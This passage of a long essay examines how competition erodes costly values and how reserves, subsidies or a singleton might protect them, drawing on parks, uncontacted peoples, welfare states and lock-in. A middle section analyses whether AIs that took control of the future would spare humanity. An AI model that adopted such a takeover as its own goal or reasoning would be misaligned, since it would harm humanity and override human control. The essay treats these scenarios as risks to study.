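The second kind weakens Millidge's objection. Someone who values leisure and peace may welcome a return to them even if it lowers fitness. Hanson would answer that "maladaptive lineages go away", and that whatever else they cared about goes with them. He expects the world's population and economy to shrink, and groups such as the Amish and the Haredim to become dominant within a few centuries. Their descendants would then become rich and start to drift too. Falling birth rates are his strongest evidence of harmful drift. He also mentions mental illness, drug addiction and excessive regulation,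 but these could have many other causes.

People can also use slack deliberately, which genes cannot. A commenter on *Studies On Slack* gives the example of two scientists with secure jobs. One cares only about comfort and plays video games, while the other wants to make discoveries and can now attempt a difficult one. So what slack preserves depends largely on what the people who have it want. A donor who loves music will notice if an orchestra starts to play badly and can pay for better rehearsals, whereas nobody corrects a mutation in this way.

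The donor can't be sure that her grandchildren will care about music. Under strong competition, selection at least maintains whatever values help people compete. Slack removes that pressure, so each generation has to pass on its values by teaching and example, and some of its children will prefer something else. Using slack deliberately can protect a good much more reliably for a lifetime than for a thousand years. Hanson, who now looks for deliberate remedies himself, warned in October 2026 that civilisations may rise and fall forever unless people find a way to keep cultures adaptive without relying on mass death or on dividing the world into isolated groups.

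### How slack runs out

Slack shrinks whenever the number of agents grows faster than their total income. Hanson expects the Malthusian condition to return eventually unless a strong central power limits reproduction, because some groups already grow much faster than the rest. He thinks most people will be basically happy even then.

A fast-growing economy can outpace human reproduction. The Amish population would double in 22 years at its recent average rate, so if the economy doubled every year, the Amish could keep getting richer. But if minds could copy themselves, and every mind and copy made one new copy a month, the same economy would have 4,096 times as many minds after a year and only twice as much income. Average income would fall to 1/2,048 of its starting level.

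The table shows how long it would take for average income to reach subsistence.

| Average income at the start, as a multiple of subsistence | If every mind copies itself monthly | If only one mind in 1,000 does so at first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 months | 14 months |
| 100 | 7 months | 18 months |
| 1,000 | 11 months | 22 months |
| 1,000,000 | 22 months | 33 months |

Making everyone a thousand times richer at the start delays the end of slack by only 11 months. Persuading 999 of every 1,000 minds not to copy themselves delays it by the same amount, if the descendants of the remaining mind keep copying.

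Averages also don't show who owns what. If wages fell to subsistence, a mind that owned a power station and made no copies of itself could stay rich as long as its neighbours respected its property, while minds that lived by their work would earn only enough to survive.

Over seven months, a fitness cost of 1% per monthly generation lowers the ratio of a good's carriers to non-carriers by only about 7%. The good would therefore be nearly as common as before when the slack that sheltered it ran out, and anyone checking on it during those months would see little decline.

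Rivalry can use up slack even if nobody has children or makes copies. Suppose two neighbouring states each have an income of 100 units and need 60 for their people, which leaves each with 40 to spend on whatever it likes. If one buys five units of weapons, the other has to match them, and the race may continue until both spend all 40 on weapons. Both states are then no safer than before and have no money left for things like an orchestra.

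Alexander illustrates this with the strategy game Civilization. Rome and China start close together, so both have to make axes and fight from the beginning. Neither can accept an investment that would make it 10% weaker next turn but twice as strong ten turns later, because its neighbour might attack in the meantime. The Aztecs can accept it and build cities instead, because an ocean separates them from everyone else. Eventually they cross the ocean and conquer both exhausted rivals. If Rome had developed ocean-going ships first, the Aztecs would have had to make axes too.

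## Reserves and enclaves

A *reserve* is a bounded place or share of resources in which a protector deliberately keeps stronger competitors from competing. It can shelter a good with a high fitness cost, because the good's carriers don't have to grow as fast as their rivals. The ocean gave the Aztecs similar shelter, but by accident, and only until somebody could cross it.

A reserve, unlike a niche, doesn't put competitors at a disadvantage once they get in. A rat inside a bird sanctuary eats eggs as successfully as it does anywhere else, so the birds survive only as long as somebody is willing and able to keep rats out. Some communities, such as the Amish, combine a niche with a reserve, because they earn their own living under the protection of a state.

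### Parks for wildlife

Parks and other protected areas cover about 17% of the world's land. Their effect is hard to measure because governments often put them on steep, remote land that nobody wanted to farm. Researchers therefore compare protected land with unprotected land that is similar in other ways, such as slope and distance from cities.

*Mixed effectiveness of global protected areas in resisting habitat loss* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) used this method and found that protected land lost about a third less habitat than similar unprotected land. *Role of protected areas in mitigating range loss and local extinctions* (Cristiano, Pillay and colleagues, 2025) studied 483 mammal species. Places protected since the 1970s had lost 10.3% of these species by 2015, while matched unprotected places had lost 20.7%.

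*A global-level assessment of the effectiveness of protected areas* (Geldmann, Manica and colleagues, 2019) had a more discouraging result. Across 12,315 areas, protection had on average not slowed the growth of human pressure. The index used to measure that pressure combines several kinds and can rise while a forest is still standing, so the studies don't directly contradict each other.

Protection seems weakest where competition for the land is strongest. Li and colleagues found that protection had no significant effect in the areas under the heaviest human pressure or in areas near cities. *Ghost roads and the destruction of Asia-Pacific tropical forests* suggests that protection works mainly by keeping roads out. A kilometre of road inside a protected area leads to nearly as much forest loss as a kilometre outside.

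Valuable minerals attract miners even where the law protects the forest. *Global mining has undermined forest conservation within and beyond protected areas* (Ren, Hu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 11% of the forest lost to mining between 2001 and 2020 was in protected areas. From 2016 to 2020 the share was 19%, though part of the increase may be because governments protected more land.

Governments also reduce the legal protection of reserves. Golden Kroner, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertain future of protected lands and waters*, counted 3,749 cases since 1892, across 73 countries, in which a government weakened a protected area's rules, shrank the area or abolished it. Of the cases with a known cause, 62% involved industrial activities such as mining, logging and building infrastructure. In 1905, for example, the US Congress cut Yosemite National Park by 30% to allow forestry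 and mining.

The count includes some changes that few people would regret, such as a rule that let Native American tribes gather plants in national parks. Only 346 of the changes abolished an area, and governments later reversed about a quarter of them, though any old forest lost in the meantime would not grow back quickly.

### Fences against rats and stoats

New Zealand uses fenced sanctuaries to keep competitors out completely. Scofield, Cullen and Wang (2011), in *Are predator-proof fences the answer to New Zealand’s terrestrial faunal biodiversity crisis?*, examined 18 existing or planned fences enclosing 7,133 hectares. Building them cost about NZ$24 million, or $3,365 per hectare. Scofield and colleagues warned that many such sanctuaries were little more than "expensive zoos" in degraded surroundings.

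Scofield and colleagues compared the $3,365 per hectare for building a fence with trapping and poisoning on unfenced land, which cost between $11 and $155 per hectare per year. This makes fences look worse than they are, because a fence lasts about 25 years. Spread over that time, building costs about $135 per hectare per year, and repair materials add about $27. The total of about $162, before interest and labour, is slightly more than the cost of the most intensive trapping and poisoning.

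Fences also keep out animals that trapping only reduces. Innes, Lee and colleagues (2012), in *Role of predator-proof fences in restoring New Zealand’s biodiversity*, replied that sanctuaries with a complete ring of fence had kept out nearly every mammal pest except mice. At Maungatautari, the largest, counts of two native birds doubled relative to unfenced sites, and adult tree wētā, large flightless insects, became 12 times as common. Conservationists had moved 40 species into fenced sanctuaries in ten years. An eight-year study at the Orokonui sanctuary, described in Hakai Magazine, found that some benefits also reach the land outside.

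Both sides agree that the work never ends. If a tree falls on the fence, predators soon find the gap. Scofield and colleagues argue that a population that will always need a fence is not self-sustaining. Innes and colleagues answer that the same is true of vulnerable species almost everywhere in New Zealand. Even islands need guarding, since pests returned 28 times to islands that people had cleared.

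### Peoples who refuse contact

North Sentinel is an Indian island of about 60 square kilometres in the Bay of Bengal. Its inhabitants drive visitors away with bows and spears. India gave up trying to contact them in the 1990s and forbids anyone to land. In 2018 islanders killed an American missionary who had repeatedly tried to reach them, as LAB recounts in *Survival International report*. India did not punish the islanders.

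The island has no known minerals and no harbour that anyone wants, so India gives up very little by leaving it alone. The Shompen of Great Nicobar, another Indian island, also live in a tribal reserve. According to Mongabay's *India’s isolated island tribes need autonomy to survive rising threats, says scholar* (2026), the government's proposed development project there overlaps with their homes and foraging grounds, and they have not consented to it. The plans include a huge industrial port. India protects both peoples with the same kind of reserve, but Great Nicobar is worth much more to outsiders.

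Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) counts at least 196 peoples or groups who live without contact with outsiders, 124 of them in Brazil. Logging threatens nearly 65% of them, mining more than 40% and drug gangs more than 30%. Contact alone can be fatal, because these peoples have no immunity to common diseases. In the Brazilian Amazon, disease typically kills more than 80% of a newly contacted people.

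Survival International believes that almost half of the world's uncontacted peoples could disappear within ten years. This is a warning rather than a measurement, because the organization campaigns on their behalf and nobody can count them exactly. Still, the threats it lists match the record of parks, where most of the danger also comes from people who want timber, minerals or land.

Legal protection can also arrive very late, and Survival International calls laws "worthless without enforcement". Brazil's government confirmed in 1999 that the isolated Kawahiva existed and began to mark out their territory in 2001. Mongabay's *Brazil marks borders for isolated Indigenous group in the Amazon after decades* (2026) reports that government agents put up the last of about 140 boundary signs in July 2026. In the meantime, loggers and land-grabbers invaded the forest.

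### When the protector breaks the promise

In the 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie, the United States promised the Sioux a large reservation that included the Black Hills. Six years later an army expedition found gold there. The army at first turned miners back, and the government offered to buy the hills. When the Sioux refused to sell, President Ulysses Grant had the army stop keeping miners out. War followed, and in 1877 Congress took the hills with the signatures of only about a tenth of adult Sioux men, though the treaty required the consent of three-quarters.

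The Sioux had no higher authority to appeal to. In 1903 the US Supreme Court ruled that Congress could break treaties with Native American nations without their consent. In 1980 the court ruled that the Sioux were owed more than $100 million for the Black Hills, but they have refused the money because they want the land.

The government also broke up reservations that had no gold. From 1887 it divided many of them into family plots and sold much of the remainder to settlers. Native American land shrank from 138 million acres to 48 million by 1934. A few reservation boundaries still hold in law, although the tribes lost land inside them. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that the Creek reservation in Oklahoma still existed because Congress had never abolished it, but the ruling did not return the land the Creek had lost.

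### What makes a reserve last

A protector that acts on its own values will keep a reserve as long as

value of keeping it + expected penalty for breaking it > income from opening it + cost of guarding it

Suppose a state values a reserve at $5 million a year, spends $1 million a year guarding it, and could earn $2 million a year from its timber. The state will keep the reserve even if nobody would punish it for opening it. If prospectors then find gold worth $50 million a year, the state will open the reserve unless it expects a penalty of more than $46 million a year.

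| Reserve | What outsiders want | Who could punish a breach | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Sentinel | Very little | Islanders, but only small landing parties | Intact |
| Great Nicobar | A site for a port | Indian courts and voters | The government plans to build |
| Kawahiva territory | Timber and farmland | Brazilian authorities | Loggers and land-grabbers invaded |
| Black Hills | Gold | Nobody, after the Sioux lost the war | Broken after nine years |

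The people inside can rarely punish the protector, because a protector that can hold off everyone else is usually stronger than they are. The penalty has to come from courts, voters or allies. Local defenders can still help against weaker intruders. Li and colleagues found that land controlled by Indigenous peoples and local communities resisted habitat loss better than government-run land. In Brazil, Guajajara volunteers patrol a forest they share with isolated Awá. In November 2026 about 20 Awá approached a Guajajara village, according to Mongabay's *Rare encounter with isolated Indigenous Awá people in Brazil exposes vulnerability* (2026), and activists feared for their safety.

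The motive to protect a reserve also has to last, because opponents may need to win only once. Golden Kroner and colleagues report that Congress approved oil and gas development in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge in 2017, after 114 unsuccessful proposals over 30 years. If each of 114 proposals had a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass would have been 68%. A reserve has even odds of lasting a million years only if the chance of losing it in any one year is below about one in 1.4 million.

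### Would stronger AIs leave humanity a reserve?

If AIs far more capable than people took control of the future, they might still leave humanity the Earth. Some people find this likely because the rest of the solar system is so much larger. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that having so much else would not give the AIs a reason to be generous.

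An AI that wanted as much energy as possible could surround the Sun with solar collectors. To spare Earth, it would have to leave a gap. Earth has a radius of about 6,370 kilometres and is about 150 million kilometres from the Sun, so the share of sunlight it intercepts is

(6,370 km)² ÷ (4 × (150,000,000 km)²) ≈ 4.5 parts in ten billion

Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't send $77 to everyone who asks.

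How much sunlight the AI gives up depends on the gap it leaves between its collectors. Earth moves, so the gap would have to move with it. If the collectors could not move out of the way, the AI would have to leave a ring open along Earth's whole orbit, nearly 100,000 times as large as the moving gap.

| What the AI leaves for people | Share of the Sun's output | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
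| Energy to run 8 billion human bodies | 2 parts in a million billion | Less than a tenth of a cent |
| The sunlight that reaches Earth | 4.5 parts in ten billion | $77 |
| A fixed gap along Earth's whole orbit | 4 parts in 100,000 | $7 million |
| The entire Sun | All of it | $170 billion |

The last row matters because an AI might want the Sun's matter as well as its light. *On Eating the Sun* notes that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. An AI that took the Sun apart could still keep people alive with artificial light, but only if it wanted to.

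An AI has no economic reason to leave Earth's sunlight to people if it can make more from that sunlight than they would pay for it. Economists since David Ricardo have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but Yudkowsky replies that the stronger side could still gain more by taking the weaker side's land. European settlers, for example, could trade with Native Americans but often preferred to have their land.

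Yudkowsky's argument applies to AIs that don't care about people at all. Paul Christiano, who formulated the strategy-stealing assumption, doubts that AIs would care so little. He argued this in a 2023 debate with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. People often have some concern for weaker beings, and AIs that learn from people might acquire a little of it. Sparing humanity would take so few resources that even very slight concern could be enough. Christiano did not consider this safe. That year he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance of a takeover that kills most people at 11%.

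Suppose an AI gave people a trillionth of everything it had. While it had only the Sun's output, people would get about 500 times the energy their bodies need, but only a 450th of the sunlight that reaches Earth. If it later controlled 100 billion similar stars, people would get a tenth of a star's output, more than 200 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth. Humanity would therefore be in the most danger early on, when the AI had few resources and people could still get in its way.

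Soares objects that an AI's slight concern for people is unlikely to take the form they would want. It might care about something that resembles human welfare and find a way to satisfy that interest with fewer resources, much as people who liked wolves ended up with lapdogs. Yudkowsky adds that there are far more ways to spend $77 than even Arnault could afford, so nobody should expect a random whim to favour humanity.

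Nature reserves give both sides some support. People have set aside about a sixth of the world's land for nature, a far larger share than 4.5 parts in ten billion. But they chose what to protect according to their own tastes. New Zealand protects birds in its sanctuaries by killing rats and stoats, and an AI that kept Earth as a reserve might likewise care more about something other than people.

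Even an AI that wanted to protect people might not keep doing so. The reserve would take few of its resources, but people would probably have no way to punish the AI for violating it, and the reserve would last only if the AI's successors kept the same motive. The AI could also have more to lose by keeping the reserve if people inside it began to build a rival AI.

### What lies outside the fence

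If humanity kept Earth's sunlight, AIs would still have more than 99.9999999% of the Sun's output. Music and friendship could survive inside such a reserve, but Bostrom's objection to a dwindling share of the world fully applies to it.

A reserve would protect care for others less well than it would protect music. People in a reserve could look after one another and the animals around them. The reserve can also protect their wish to care for strangers, but most strangers would be out of reach. If AIs created suffering minds elsewhere, people in the reserve could do nothing to help them.

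The fence also doesn't stop competition inside it, just as mice often remain inside New Zealand's fences. If the Amish kept growing at the average rate they have had since 2017, they alone would number 10 billion in about 320 years. Humanity could then return to the Malthusian condition even if AI left the planet entirely alone.

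## Subsidy, enforcement and a power without rivals

A society can let everyone compete and subsidize the people who pursue a good that puts them at a disadvantage, instead of shielding that good from competition. Suppose half its members spend a fifth of their working time caring for people who can never repay them. Each carer produces 80 units a year and everyone else produces 100, so the others gradually outgrow them. If the society takes 10% of what non-carers produce and divides it equally among the carers, everyone ends up with 90 units and neither group outgrows the other.

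A fixed levy also corrects any drift in the numbers. If carers fall to a quarter of the population, each one receives the levy from three non-carers and has 110 units, compared with a non-carer's 90. If carers rise to three-quarters, each receives only about three units, and non-carers grow faster. Carers therefore have an advantage when they are rare, and their share of the population settles at

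rate of the levy ÷ cost of the good

In the example this is 10% ÷ 20%, or a half. The society's total output then falls short of what it could be by exactly the rate of the levy.

| Levy on non-carers | Share of carers at which the population settles | Output per person, if a society without carers produces 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 99 |
| 5% | 25% | 95 |
| 10% | 50% | 90 |
| 20% | Everyone | 80 |

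The society still falls behind outsiders who do not pay, as with the transfers that supported leisure. Suppose a neighbour has no carers, both societies reinvest the same share of their output, and the neighbour grows by 5% a year. The society with the 10% levy then grows by 4.5%, and after a century its neighbour is 1.6 times as rich.

People who move can undermine the levy much sooner. A non-carer who leaves gains ten units by escaping the levy, and a carer who arrives gains ten by receiving it. If half the non-carers leave, each carer receives five units instead of ten. A society could close its border, as East Germany did in 1961 when too many skilled workers were leaving, but it would then be holding people against their will.

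### Bostrom's remedies

Bostrom proposes a similar levy for the future in which minds outsource their functions until nobody conscious is left. Banning outsourcing would be wasteful, because it is the most efficient way to do many tasks. He would prefer to tax it and subsidise "eudaemonic" agents, his term for minds that keep consciousness and the activities they enjoy for their own sake. Under a tax of five units per task, a mind would still outsource a task if that saved 30 units, but would do it itself if outsourcing saved only two.

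Bostrom argues that a free market would probably provide too little support for such minds, even if people who value them paid for them voluntarily. Highly productive agents could rob the others, either openly or by getting unfair laws passed. Even if existing property were perfectly protected, those agents could still claim unowned resources in space.

Eudaemonic agents' values may also change. If some lose interest in everything except growth, at least as many others have to change in the opposite direction to compensate. Bostrom suggests that a mind about to alter itself could give trusted agents, perhaps including a copy of itself, the power to reverse the change if its earlier self would have objected.

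The third reason is that everyone who cares about the survival of eudaemonic agents benefits from it, whether or not they helped to pay. Suppose a million people would each be willing to pay $50 to keep such agents in existence, and doing so costs $20 million. They would all be better off if each contributed $20. But one person's $20 is only a millionth of the total, so each is tempted to keep the money, and the fund never gets started. Bostrom therefore imagines a compulsory "eudaemonics conservation fund".

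None of these remedies helps a society whose rivals refuse to adopt them. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with no outside rival, could control evolution permanently. His *What is a Singleton?* (2006) describes it as able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control major features of its territory, including taxes. Under a singleton, the 10% levy would still reduce output from 100 units to 90, but no neighbour would be producing 100.

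Eudaemonic agents might also survive a general war over resources. Each side would probably include both eudaemonic agents and others, and Bostrom thinks advanced minds might be able to prove that they had permanently committed to an alliance. Eudaemonic agents who joined the winning side early could then be safe forever. But an alliance that wins the war and enforces its laws on everyone is already a singleton, and Bostrom would prefer to reach one without fighting.

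### Do large welfare states grow more slowly?

The case for a singleton depends partly on the premise that subsidies make a society fall steadily behind. The economic historian Peter Lindert compared more than 20 countries over 140 years and found that those with larger budgets for social programmes had no net loss of output, skills or work, a result he calls the "free-lunch puzzle". Some programmes, such as unemployment pay, discourage work, but public schools make people more productive and public health care lengthens their working lives, which makes up for the loss.

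Countries that spend more on welfare also usually choose taxes that do less damage to growth. Marginal Revolution's *Is the welfare state good for growth?* (2004) stresses this qualification, which comes from Lindert's own work. A badly designed tax does more harm in a country that collects half of national income than in one that collects a tenth, so heavy spenders have more reason to avoid one.

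*Government Size and Growth* (Bergh and Henrekson, 2011), a survey, provides the main evidence on the other side. Of the seven studies it covers that followed rich countries over time, five found slower growth where government was larger. An increase of ten percentage points in government's share of the economy went with annual growth 0.5 to 1 point lower. If that gap lasted a century, a country growing by 2% a year would end up 1.6 to 2.7 times as rich as an otherwise identical rival with the larger government.

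Colombier (2015) disputed that economists are close to a consensus on this, and argued that Bergh and Henrekson relied on a flawed dataset when they dismissed a contrary result. In a 2016 reply, Bergh and Henrekson defended their conclusion and cited newer papers that supported it.

Lindert counts social spending, while Bergh and Henrekson count all taxes or all government spending. Recessions can bias both measures, because they shrink the economy and put more people on unemployment pay, which can make it look as if the spending caused the recession. Lindert says this bias makes it more remarkable that he finds no harm. Bergh and Henrekson say the bias does not explain the harm they find.

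Bergh and Henrekson also have to explain why Scandinavian countries have done well with high taxes. They suggest that people there trust one another enough to make large government work, or that these countries compensate with market-friendly policies in other areas. Bergh and Karlsson, in *Government size and growth*, found some evidence for the second explanation.

Over centuries of competition, it matters most whether a tax lowers income once or slows growth permanently. In older economic models, income falls to a lower path after the tax, then grows as fast as technology allows. In newer models, investment in skills and research drives technology, so a tax that discourages that investment can slow growth for as long as the tax lasts.

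A society that falls behind once can still keep pace afterwards, especially if it can copy its rivals' inventions. *Can't We All Be More Like Scandinavians?*, by Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier, models some countries as choosing "cutthroat" capitalism, with more inequality and more innovation, while others choose a "cuddly" kind and use the cutthroat countries' inventions. The cuddly countries are poorer, though their people may be better off, and the proportional gap doesn't widen over time. Noahpinion's *Cutthroat capitalism vs cuddly capitalism* objects that a safety net may encourage people to take risks and start firms, in which case the cuddly countries need not be less inventive.

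If growth comes mainly from ideas that anyone can copy, the society with the 10% levy could stay 10% poorer than its neighbour for ever without falling further behind. That would be a serious exception to Bostrom's argument. It would not apply to a race for energy or stars, which can't be copied, so each side's growth depends on what it reinvests.

Lindert's free lunch also depends on what the money buys. Schools and clinics have the hidden advantage of increasing output, but nursing a dying stranger doesn't increase it. If a country spent an extra 1% of national income on such care, Bergh and Henrekson's estimates would imply that its growth would be 0.05 to 0.1 points slower each year. Studies of a few dozen countries could hardly detect an effect that small, but after 1,000 years an otherwise identical rival that didn't spend the money would be 1.6 to 2.7 times as rich.

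### Why concerts keep getting more expensive

In *Performing Arts: The Economic Dilemma* (1966), the economists William Baumol and William Bowen explained why orchestras and theatres seem to need more and more support. A Beethoven quartet takes four players as long to perform now as when he wrote it, while a factory worker today produces many times as much. Musicians' pay has to rise more or less in line with other people's, or hardly anyone would become a musician, so concerts keep getting more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Between 1843 and 1964, the New York Philharmonic's cost per concert rose by about 2.5% a year while wholesale prices rose by 1%, which made a concert about six times as expensive relative to wholesale goods.

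Music can become more expensive without becoming a heavier burden. Suppose 100 of a society's 10,000 workers are musicians, and over a century everyone else becomes seven times as productive. A concert now costs seven times as many goods, but the society also has about seven times as many to pay with. Music still takes 1% of its labour, and a rival without musicians has the same 1% advantage as before.

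The danger is that people will judge the subsidy by its price. If the society had fixed its support for music as a quantity of goods, support that first paid for 100 musicians would pay for only 14 after a century. To keep 100, the society would have to increase the subsidy sevenfold, and at every increase somebody could object that music was getting too expensive. Recordings make the objection more tempting, because they let one performance reach millions of listeners. A rival could use recordings to keep its workers cheerful with hardly any musicians, but recordings would not satisfy people who value playing together in front of an audience.

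Lindert argues in *Real and Imagined Threats to the Welfare State* that the real threats to welfare states are demographic and political, not economic. A country can afford a subsidy for centuries and still end it after one election. In Israel, full-time religious study has risen and fallen with government policy even while the country grew richer.

### Three ways to stop competition from deciding

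Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He writes that a world government, strong coordination among separate powers, or a strong advantage for defenders could prevent this.

A world government could ban practices that help in competition but do harm in the long run. It might form through voluntary agreements, or through conquest by a country whose economy had grown much faster than the others. The Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%. A similar leap might raise a country that started at 15% to 95%. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and Assadi points out that a world government would have to last extraordinarily long to make much difference. If it broke up after a million years, there would still be competition for most of the time that Earth can support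 life.

Coordination sometimes works without a government. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, were at risk of overfishing their waters. They limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots, drew lots for starting positions and moved one spot along each day. They policed the system themselves. States, with no government above them, later agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

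The fishers could watch one another, and they all wanted fish to remain. But rival states often can't tell how strong the other side is, or trust it to keep its word. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war, so they avoid one by giving it 60% of the disputed land. The land makes the first country stronger, so it can later demand more.

Assadi discusses two possible solutions. Countries could deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke an agreement, or jointly build robots to enforce it. But each side would have to be sure the other had not sabotaged the robots. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote harmless-looking code to cheat in an imaginary nuclear inspection. The winning program accepted objects with very little nuclear material as real warheads, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

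If defense is much easier than attack, a society can keep values that make it less competitive without needing an agreement with its rivals. The Andaman Islanders could keep hunting and gathering while farmers were replacing hunter-gatherers on the continents, because ships could not yet reach the islands. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies so completely that nothing can travel between them. Whoever holds one of these groups could then devote it to music or care without fear of invasion, but they would first have to win it and keep wanting those things until the separation.

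Assadi combines the three conditions into a minimum estimate:

chance of an evolutionary future ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier conditions have failed. Someone who puts each at 50% should give an evolutionary future at least a 12.5% chance. For a minimum of 1%, they would have to put each at about 21%. The formula assumes that humanity survives and keeps control of its AI systems, and that nothing except these three conditions could stop competition from deciding the future. It doesn't measure how bad such a future would be.

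### Institutions that do not wear out

Governments have been too short-lived to protect anything for a million years. They have fallen to invasion, rebellion and new technologies, or changed course when leaders died. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, could make such lasting protection possible. A dominant institution staffed by loyal AI systems would have no foreign enemies, no ageing leaders and no army that might change sides.

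Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that, without old age, the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer. It would matter more if a ruler no longer needed human supporters.

Such an institution would first have to preserve its aims. It could store a mind that understood them on many computers and correct any damaged copy by majority vote. If each copy has a 1% chance of an error at a given point and errors are independent, a vote among three copies goes wrong about 0.03% of the time, and among five about 0.001%. Storing the copies on different continents would prevent a single earthquake or fire from destroying them all.

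An AI that is stored perfectly may still change its aims as it learns. Human values seem to be spread through many habits and intuitions, and if AI values are similar, new experience could change them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting the original mind whenever an important decision comes up, telling it only what it needs to know and asking for its judgement. The institution could also brief several copies differently and compare their answers.

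These checks work much better against random errors than against shared ones. If the original misunderstood its makers, all its copies will agree on the same mistake. Nobody yet knows how to reliably give an AI a chosen set of values. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that lasting institutions are feasible, not that anyone will build them. They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, because an institution could survive that long even if it stopped all progress. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, unless it met aliens.

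The idea might make a levy for subsidies possible without a world government. Two rival societies could jointly design an AI that collected the 10% in both and had enough power to prevent either from ending the levy, so neither would lose ground to the other. The philosopher William MacAskill discusses such treaties in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), and adds that each side would have to verify that all police and military AI in both countries obeyed the treaty. A third society that had not signed could still outgrow them both.

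### What may become fixed this century

MacAskill expects that decisions within the lifetimes of people alive today could shape the whole future, and that uncertainty about how good that future will be may shrink by about a third this century. He thinks most of that reduction will have causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. For example, people who never die could hold power indefinitely. People who design their successors could give them the values of the day, and a zealot could edit their own mind to make doubt impossible. If defenders have a lasting advantage in space, whoever claims a star first may keep it for good.

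A government would not need the technology for permanent rule at the outset. MacAskill describes one that can secure its power for ten years, then uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. After 20 successful steps, it would have held power for more than ten million years. If each step had a 99% chance of success, the chance of completing all 20 would be 82%. By contrast, a government with a 1% risk of falling each year would have a 37% chance of lasting a century.

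The same process could protect care for strangers or destroy it, depending on who starts it. MacAskill worries that people who become dictators are unusually likely to be cruel. He imagines Stalin filling the government, the police and the army with copies of himself. A later dictator might not need to spy on people, because he could design subjects who loved him.

### The price of enforcement

Any power that can make the whole world pay for care can also impose something terrible on it. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, considers a global totalitarian state the worst case for freedom, because people under it could not see a better society anywhere else. Caplan argues that seeing richer and happier countries helped destroy the Soviet Communist Party's faith in its own system. Bostrom also admits that a singleton would increase the risk of permanent worldwide oppression.

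A world government could also stagnate because it would have no rivals. A badly run country today falls behind its neighbours, which gives its rulers a reason to improve and its citizens something to compare it with. A world government would have no neighbours to create these pressures. Caplan points out that a regime afraid of losing power would find it much easier to "avoid all change" than to distinguish safe changes from dangerous ones.

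Even a well-meaning institution could make the wrong values permanent. MacAskill compares restarting an original AI to letting the US Supreme Court consult the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton about the constitution they helped to write. But Madison enslaved more than 100 people. The original constitution also required states to return people who had escaped from slavery, so a machine that had faithfully enforced it without amendments would still be returning them today.

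Finnveden and colleagues suggest building institutions that resist every change except those from approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. This would allow people to correct mistakes, but it could also let selection back in. Suppose 1,000 minds vote on whether to keep the levy for care, and one mind that opposes it copies itself every month, as does each of its copies. After ten months, that mind and its copies have 1,024 votes, and everyone else has 999. To stop minds from winning votes by copying themselves, the institution would have to restrict copying or give copies less than a full vote.

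Carlsmith is uneasy about such restrictions, though he thinks the best futures probably require some. No agreement would satisfy locusts, so other agents would have to prevent their creation or stop them before they grew strong. Carlsmith compares this to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him. A power that suppresses new kinds of minds in case they become dangerous may also suppress minds that would have been better than their makers. Carlsmith adds that guilds and monopolies have often excluded newcomers just to protect themselves.

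Bostrom's version of a singleton is much less intrusive. It could be a democratic government, an alliance, or even a moral code that everyone shared and that ensured its own enforcement. It would have to restrict only agents that threatened to reduce the resources of eudaemonic agents. Many agents that lacked consciousness or joy could remain because they would be useful. For example, robots that felt nothing but made the world richer could leave eudaemonic agents with more resources, even if the eudaemonic agents' share of the total fell. The singleton could also allow experiments and intervene later if one turned out badly.

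Waiting works only if the singleton notices the danger in time. An agent that starts with a millionth of the singleton's resources and doubles them every month will catch up in about 20 months. After 13 months it still has less than 1% of the singleton's resources and may look harmless. A minimal singleton would therefore need either limits on how fast anyone could grow or very thorough surveillance, though its inhabitants might hardly notice it in daily life.

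Distance makes surveillance harder, because a colony thousands of light-years away could rebel long before anyone at home heard about it. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could give its colonists a basic desire to obey its laws and to pass that desire on, and could postpone settling space until it knew how to do this reliably. It could wait because no rival would be there to settle space first.

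A power without rivals on Earth might still meet one from another world. Finnveden and colleagues consider aliens the most likely threat to an otherwise stable civilisation, since they could already be stronger at first contact. Carlsmith agrees that a civilisation that had restrained itself could lose to one that had not, though he guesses that life is too rare for any other civilisation to be within reach.
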